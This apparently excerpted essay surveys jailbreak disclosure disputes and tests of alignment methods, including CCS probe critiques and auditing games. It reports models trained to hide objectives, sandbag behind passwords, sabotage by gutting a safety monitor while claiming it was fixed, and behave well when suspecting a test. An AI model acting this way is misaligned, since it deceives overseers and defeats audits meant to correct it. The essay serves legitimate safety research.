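FAR.AI describes passing its test as a minimum. According to its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), failing guarantees that a model's safeguards are below the state of the art, but a model that passes may still be insecure. AutoAttack had the same role for image classifiers. The first version of FAR.AI's standard leaves out the more complex attacks that adapt to the model, so the two models that passed did not face a full adaptive attack in this test.

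One of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, soon provided an example of the difference. Five days after the launch, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentioned a universal jailbreak that had been used to get help with cyberattacks from the model. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he wasn't a rival disputing the leaderboard. The leaderboard results are still evidence that defenses differ in strength and that investment helps. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses. Gleave had been fairly pessimistic about such defenses until recently, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

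### Who decides whether a safeguard is broken

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the bypass but called it minor, because weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

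Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would let only those through. This is sensible engineering, but getting past the filters therefore doesn't necessarily refute the company's claim about preventing harm. To test that claim, outsiders need to know in advance which requests count as harmful, and Anthropic published detailed categories only after the dispute.

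Anthropic published a draft scale that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The same jailbreak can therefore get a different rating later. One that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have been rated severe in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the scale a poor record of whether safeguards are improving. Tests of adversarial-example defenses don't have this problem, because examples that refuted a claim of 90% robust accuracy in 2018 still refute it.

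Companies and researchers also disagree about what a reported jailbreak produced. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had examined a researcher's supposed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and the rest contained only public information. Without a fixed copy of the whole system, other people can't reliably settle such a dispute by running the attack again.

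Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that the companies usually judge the results themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to weapons, but entrants must sign confidentiality agreements and can't see the full grading criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and publish it after coordinating the timing with the company.

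Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a working jailbreak might help someone build a weapon, whereas a picture of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole is safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accepted that researchers should keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential. They wanted researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix, and they wanted an independent organization to grade those findings.

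Outside testers can also learn more if a developer lets them test each layer of protection separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same OpenAI model with different safeguards switched on. With the biological filters off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so someone who tested only those would not have found the weakness.

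## Whether alignment methods can be broken in the same way

An attacker can refute a claim about a safeguard by getting one forbidden answer past it. The claims made for alignment methods are broader: that a system pursues the aims its developers intended, or that an audit would show if it didn't. One bad answer rarely settles such a claim, because a model that writes faulty code, for example, may be sabotaging the project or may just be bad at programming.

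### What a break would need

A tester who wants to break an alignment method needs roughly what the attackers of image classifiers had: a fixed copy of the model and the method, a falsifiable claim, limits on what the tester may do (such as changing the prompts but not the weights), and a test that shows whether the method failed.

The test is the hardest part to supply because nobody has a list of the facts and aims a language model has learned, whereas everyone can agree that a picture of a cat shows a cat. Researchers get around this by using questions that people can already answer, or by training a hidden aim into a model and asking other people to find it.

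### Contrast-consistent search

A language model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters can't spot. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed reading the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a text, instead of its written output. They hoped the activations would show whether a statement is true.

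To find it without labels, they used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They expected few other features in a model to follow this rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
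4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns a text's activations into a probability $p$ that the text is true.

If $x^+$ is the "Yes" text and $x^-$ the "No" text, the probe's loss for one question is

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The minimum is there to stop the probe from giving every text 0.5. If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

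This formula does not indicate whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. That requires labels, although they also described a way to choose without labels in principle.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any lean toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of each real question. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 83.8% on the same model.

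Burns and colleagues noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may have confused the model instead of misleading it. The result is therefore uncertain evidence for what an alignment researcher would want, a probe that still finds the truth when a model writes falsehoods. Burns and colleagues also hadn't tested CCS on a model that actively lies, because they knew of no way to set up such a test.

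### A proof, and the word "banana"

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has no particular connection to knowledge. Take any rule $h$ that sorts questions into two groups, labeled 0 and 1. For example, $h(q)$ could be 1 if question $q$ has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

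This probe only counts letters, yet it gets the lowest possible loss. Its two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both parts of the loss are zero.

They proved a similar result for probes that are less than certain. Take any trained probe and any other rule for answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's probabilities by 1 minus their value. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The new probe follows the other rule on every question and has the same loss. (This holds for a corrected version of the loss. The original slightly favors low probabilities, so in this example it would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.)

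The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A real probe can use only what is in the activations, which may not include a count of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

They began by having CCS classify movie reviews as positive or negative, using a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

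Nobody would add these words by accident, so the next experiment used something closer to ordinary text. The prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the content of the review. In a third experiment, the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else.

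These results also have limits. An instruction-trained model showed an equally clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. In the third experiment, two simpler methods that don't use labels mostly gave the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues also pointed out that the probe may be detecting only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the text, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs.

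This had some of what a break requires, since code and models were available and labeled questions provided a test. But Burns and colleagues had set no bound on the prompts, so they could have objected that they never promised anything about prompts like these. Their reported accuracy figures still stand. The critique refutes their explanation for those figures, that few features besides truth satisfy the consistency rule. The refutation needs both the proof and the experiments, because the proof covers rules that a model may not represent, and the experiments show some that it does.

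CCS seems to find whatever stands out most, which in simple data sets is often the right answer. The original paper contained a hint of this. Burns and colleagues also tried the direction in which the paired activations differ most, which doesn't use the consistency rule, and it was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracy would explain.

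Burns had suggested elsewhere that a model might contain so few truth-like features that people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Later researchers accepted the criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) treats CCS as assuming, without proof, that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after step 3.

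### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic hid an objective in a language model and tested whether people could find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model's scores have odd biases, the language model may learn to exploit them. The hidden objective was to exploit such biases.

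The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that contain movie recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the model's objective had to discover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The teams could use behavioral tests, tools for reading activations, and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of that data, and that the team without access failed. The result is therefore encouraging for a developer auditing its own model, but much less so for an outsider who has only the finished model.

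The roles differ from those in the attacks on image classifiers. Here the auditing method is the defense, and the attackers train a model to get past it. The attackers planted the objective, so they know the right answer, which gives the game the clear test that CCS lacked.

Other researchers couldn't download the original model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public copy from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it to exploit 46 of the biases, and it also began to exploit five that they had left out of training. This suggests it had learned something like a general aim rather than just 46 separate habits.

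The copy was harder to audit in one respect, because two methods that had revealed information about the original model's biases almost never worked on it. When Marks and colleagues had the original model continue a text about an assistant with strange habits, the output revealed such information in 11.4% of samples. Having it write the user's side of the conversation worked in 1.2%. The copy was trained differently, so, as with rebuilt image defenses, a result for one version may not hold for another.

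### A game that the auditors lost

A harder game concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organizers prove that the models had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

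The auditors had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%. They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes designed to detect deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. They found the sandbagging model they had missed but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

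This game came closest to an adaptive attack on an alignment method, because the team that built the models set out to defeat the auditors' techniques. The double negatives, for instance, triggered false alarms in the deception probes. The game also had an explicit bound of five percentage points on how much an honest model could lose on any test. But only one team audited the models, and Taylor and colleagues warned that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to remove than underperformance a model arrives at by its own reasoning.

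### Games in 2026

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two others without that training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the monitor was fixed.

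An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. The agent alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it summarized thousands of them.

Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained these saboteurs to hide, so the game was a minimum test, as AutoAttack was for image defenses. It is good news that the audit passed, but an audit that failed such a basic test would have been nearly useless.

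"AuditBench" comes closer to a standard benchmark. It has 56 public models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and then make ten guesses about the planted behavior. They counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool for the agent | What it does | Success rate |
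|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can only chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues raw text outside a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The agent chooses the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | The agent reads reports of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
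| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

The training method mattered as much as the tools. Agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on average on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder form of training against confession. The average fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger form, and on those models no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* had reported a higher success rate for an earlier agent, which found seven of ten planted behaviors. But someone who tests an auditing tool on only one kind of model can easily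 overrate it, just as designers overrated image defenses by testing them on handwritten digits.

Anyone with a new auditing tool can now test it on fixed models, with known answers and an automatic score. These are most of the conditions that made attacks on image classifiers productive. However, the models are still stand-ins, and Sheshadri and colleagues noted that narrow extra training may leave traces that are easier to find than those of aims that develop gradually.

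### Carlini's warning and FAR.AI's argument

In his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he was among the people in the room who knew least about alignment, and presented his own field as a warning. Gradient descent can't find the bugs in ordinary software, so people have to find them one at a time. Carlini thought alignment researchers would have to find flaws the same way, with a harder problem than his and weaker ways of checking their solutions.

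He advised them not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset" of adversarial examples, meaning one they can't solve without also solving adversarial examples. For example, a researcher who promises that no prompt will make a model explain how to build a bomb has chosen such a problem. If he is right, many existing alignment methods may fail because they depend on solving a problem of this kind.

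FAR.AI had made that argument a year earlier in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most proposals for aligning a powerful system use other AI systems as helpers, for example to score its answers or inspect it. If the helpers have exploitable weaknesses, the main system may learn to exploit them. FAR.AI gave its own rough ratings of the danger:

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
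|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people judge work they can't judge alone) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplified imitation (an imitating model puts questions to copies of itself) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are opinions, but the reasoning behind them is sound. When a reward model supplies the training signal, training also rewards the main system for exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The main system has much less opportunity to exploit mistakes in an auditing tool that a developer uses only once, at the end.

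FAR.AI also wrote that, to its knowledge, no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. This is consistent with Mądry's networks having survived, since their designers had claimed only partial robustness.

FAR.AI thought the problem could be addressed either by making the helpers robust or by designing alignment methods that still work when a helper fails. It preferred the second approach because many people had already worked on robustness with only modest success. This fits Carlini's advice, though FAR.AI conceded that the idea needed much more work.

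### Whether alignment needs worst-case robustness

One can object that an alignment method has no outside attacker choosing pixels or prompts to turn the system against its developers, so the method only has to work on inputs that occur in practice. Burns and colleagues took a similar position when they treated finding a model's knowledge as a practical problem with current models, whereas earlier theoretical work sought a method that succeeds even in the worst case.

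FAR.AI's concessions strengthen the objection. It accepted that a system with good aims isn't necessarily dangerous just because someone could trick it, that the "adversary" in training may be only gradient descent, and that imitation gives a model little incentive to exploit anything. On this view, demanding worst-case robustness holds alignment research to a standard that image classifiers failed to meet for ten years, when a lower standard might be enough.

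Carlini replied that he didn't study adversaries only because he feared them. An attack is also a quick way to find out how badly a model could behave. If an adversary can't make a model deceive its user, he said, then "randomness alone is also not going to make it work".

His inference is valid if the adversary searches at least as well as random sampling would. Attackers don't always manage this. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, found that a few thousand random tries did surprisingly well against the generative classifiers. A deployed model also receives far more requests than testers can send, so they may well miss a rare failure unless they search cleverly.

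The inference also works in only one direction, because an adversary's success doesn't show that the same failure will happen by chance. In the worked example with 3,072 pixel values, changes chosen by an adversary moved the score about 55 times as far as random changes of the same size. So if chance is the only danger, a method can fail an adversarial test and still be safe enough to use.

Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes even without an attacker. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives its top score to one answer in 10,000. A language model that never trains on those scores will produce such an answer about once in 10,000 tries. But if a developer samples a million answers during training, about 100 of them will get the mistaken top score, and training will make answers like those more common.

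A milder version of this can affect auditing tools. FAR.AI pointed out that developers put some optimization pressure on an audit if they use it to decide whether to abandon a training run. Suppose an audit misses 10% of badly aligned models, and a developer keeps training new models until one passes. If the first 20 are all badly aligned and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%.

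The objection therefore holds for only some methods. An alignment method has to withstand whatever search its users and the training process actually carry out. For a single final audit, that search may be little more than chance. A reward model faces a much stronger search, though still weaker than the worst case. The comparison changes again if the model is trying to get past the audit.

### Models that recognize a test

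An image classifier can't respond differently to a researcher's attack than to a real one, because nothing in the pixels identifies the sender. But a prompt to a language model often contains clues that it is a test, such as an implausible company or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave. Taylor and colleagues cited evidence that leading models can sometimes recognize an evaluation and behave differently during it.

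This weakens a test in a way that can be calculated. If a model misbehaves in a fraction $f$ of real situations, recognizes a fraction $r$ of tests and always behaves well in those, the tester will measure

$$(1 - r)\,f$$

With $f = 1\%$ and $r = 90\%$, the tester will find about one failure in a thousand tests instead of ten. If the model recognizes every test, the tester will find none, however often the model misbehaves elsewhere. The tester usually doesn't know $r$, so a low failure rate may mean either that the model behaves well or that it recognized most of the tests.

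One of the saboteurs in the 2026 game shows how this could happen. In a test conversation, an employee pressed it to release another AI model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether the situation was real or a test. It reasoned that if this was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then looked up the authorization code the employee had given, found that no such code existed, and refused.

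Someone who read only the answer would have counted this as good behavior, but the auditor could also see the reasoning, which exposed the model. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the model to hide its reasoning, and they listed saboteurs that recognize tests as future work. Their auditor's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

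Attackers of image classifiers got past gradient masking by studying the defense and changing how they searched for adversarial examples. An auditor can likewise make tests more realistic, read activations or train the model further, as the auditors looking for sandbagging did. Further training doesn't require the auditor to know which clue the model reacts to.

### Claims about systems that don't exist yet

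Mądry's claim was about a file that anyone could download. Alignment researchers often care most about future systems that know more than people do, but they can only test their methods on today's models.

This is a particular problem for CCS. Suppose one probe detects what is true and another detects what a well-informed person would believe. They agree on every question to which people know the answer, so no labeled test can tell them apart. They disagree only where people are wrong or ignorant, which is where the method would be most useful. Farquhar and colleagues noted that training probes with labels doesn't solve this, because people would have to supply correct labels for things they don't know.

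It is also unclear whether future systems will be easier or harder to exploit. FAR.AI considered whether vulnerability comes from limited ability and will disappear as systems improve. Its researchers had helped test this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained an opponent specifically to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of its games. FAR.AI acknowledged that Go is a narrow task, but a program designed to beat opponents should have been unusually hard to exploit.

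In 2023, FAR.AI guessed that there was a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. It counted the problem as solved as long as attackers couldn't in practice exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. No experiment available then could have checked these guesses.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by making narrower claims. Treutlein and colleagues concluded only that their audit would probably detect current Claude models that were openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Someone could refute this by training another such model that passes the same audit. For now, only Anthropic can try, because outsiders have neither the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor the internal work records that the company used to train its saboteurs.
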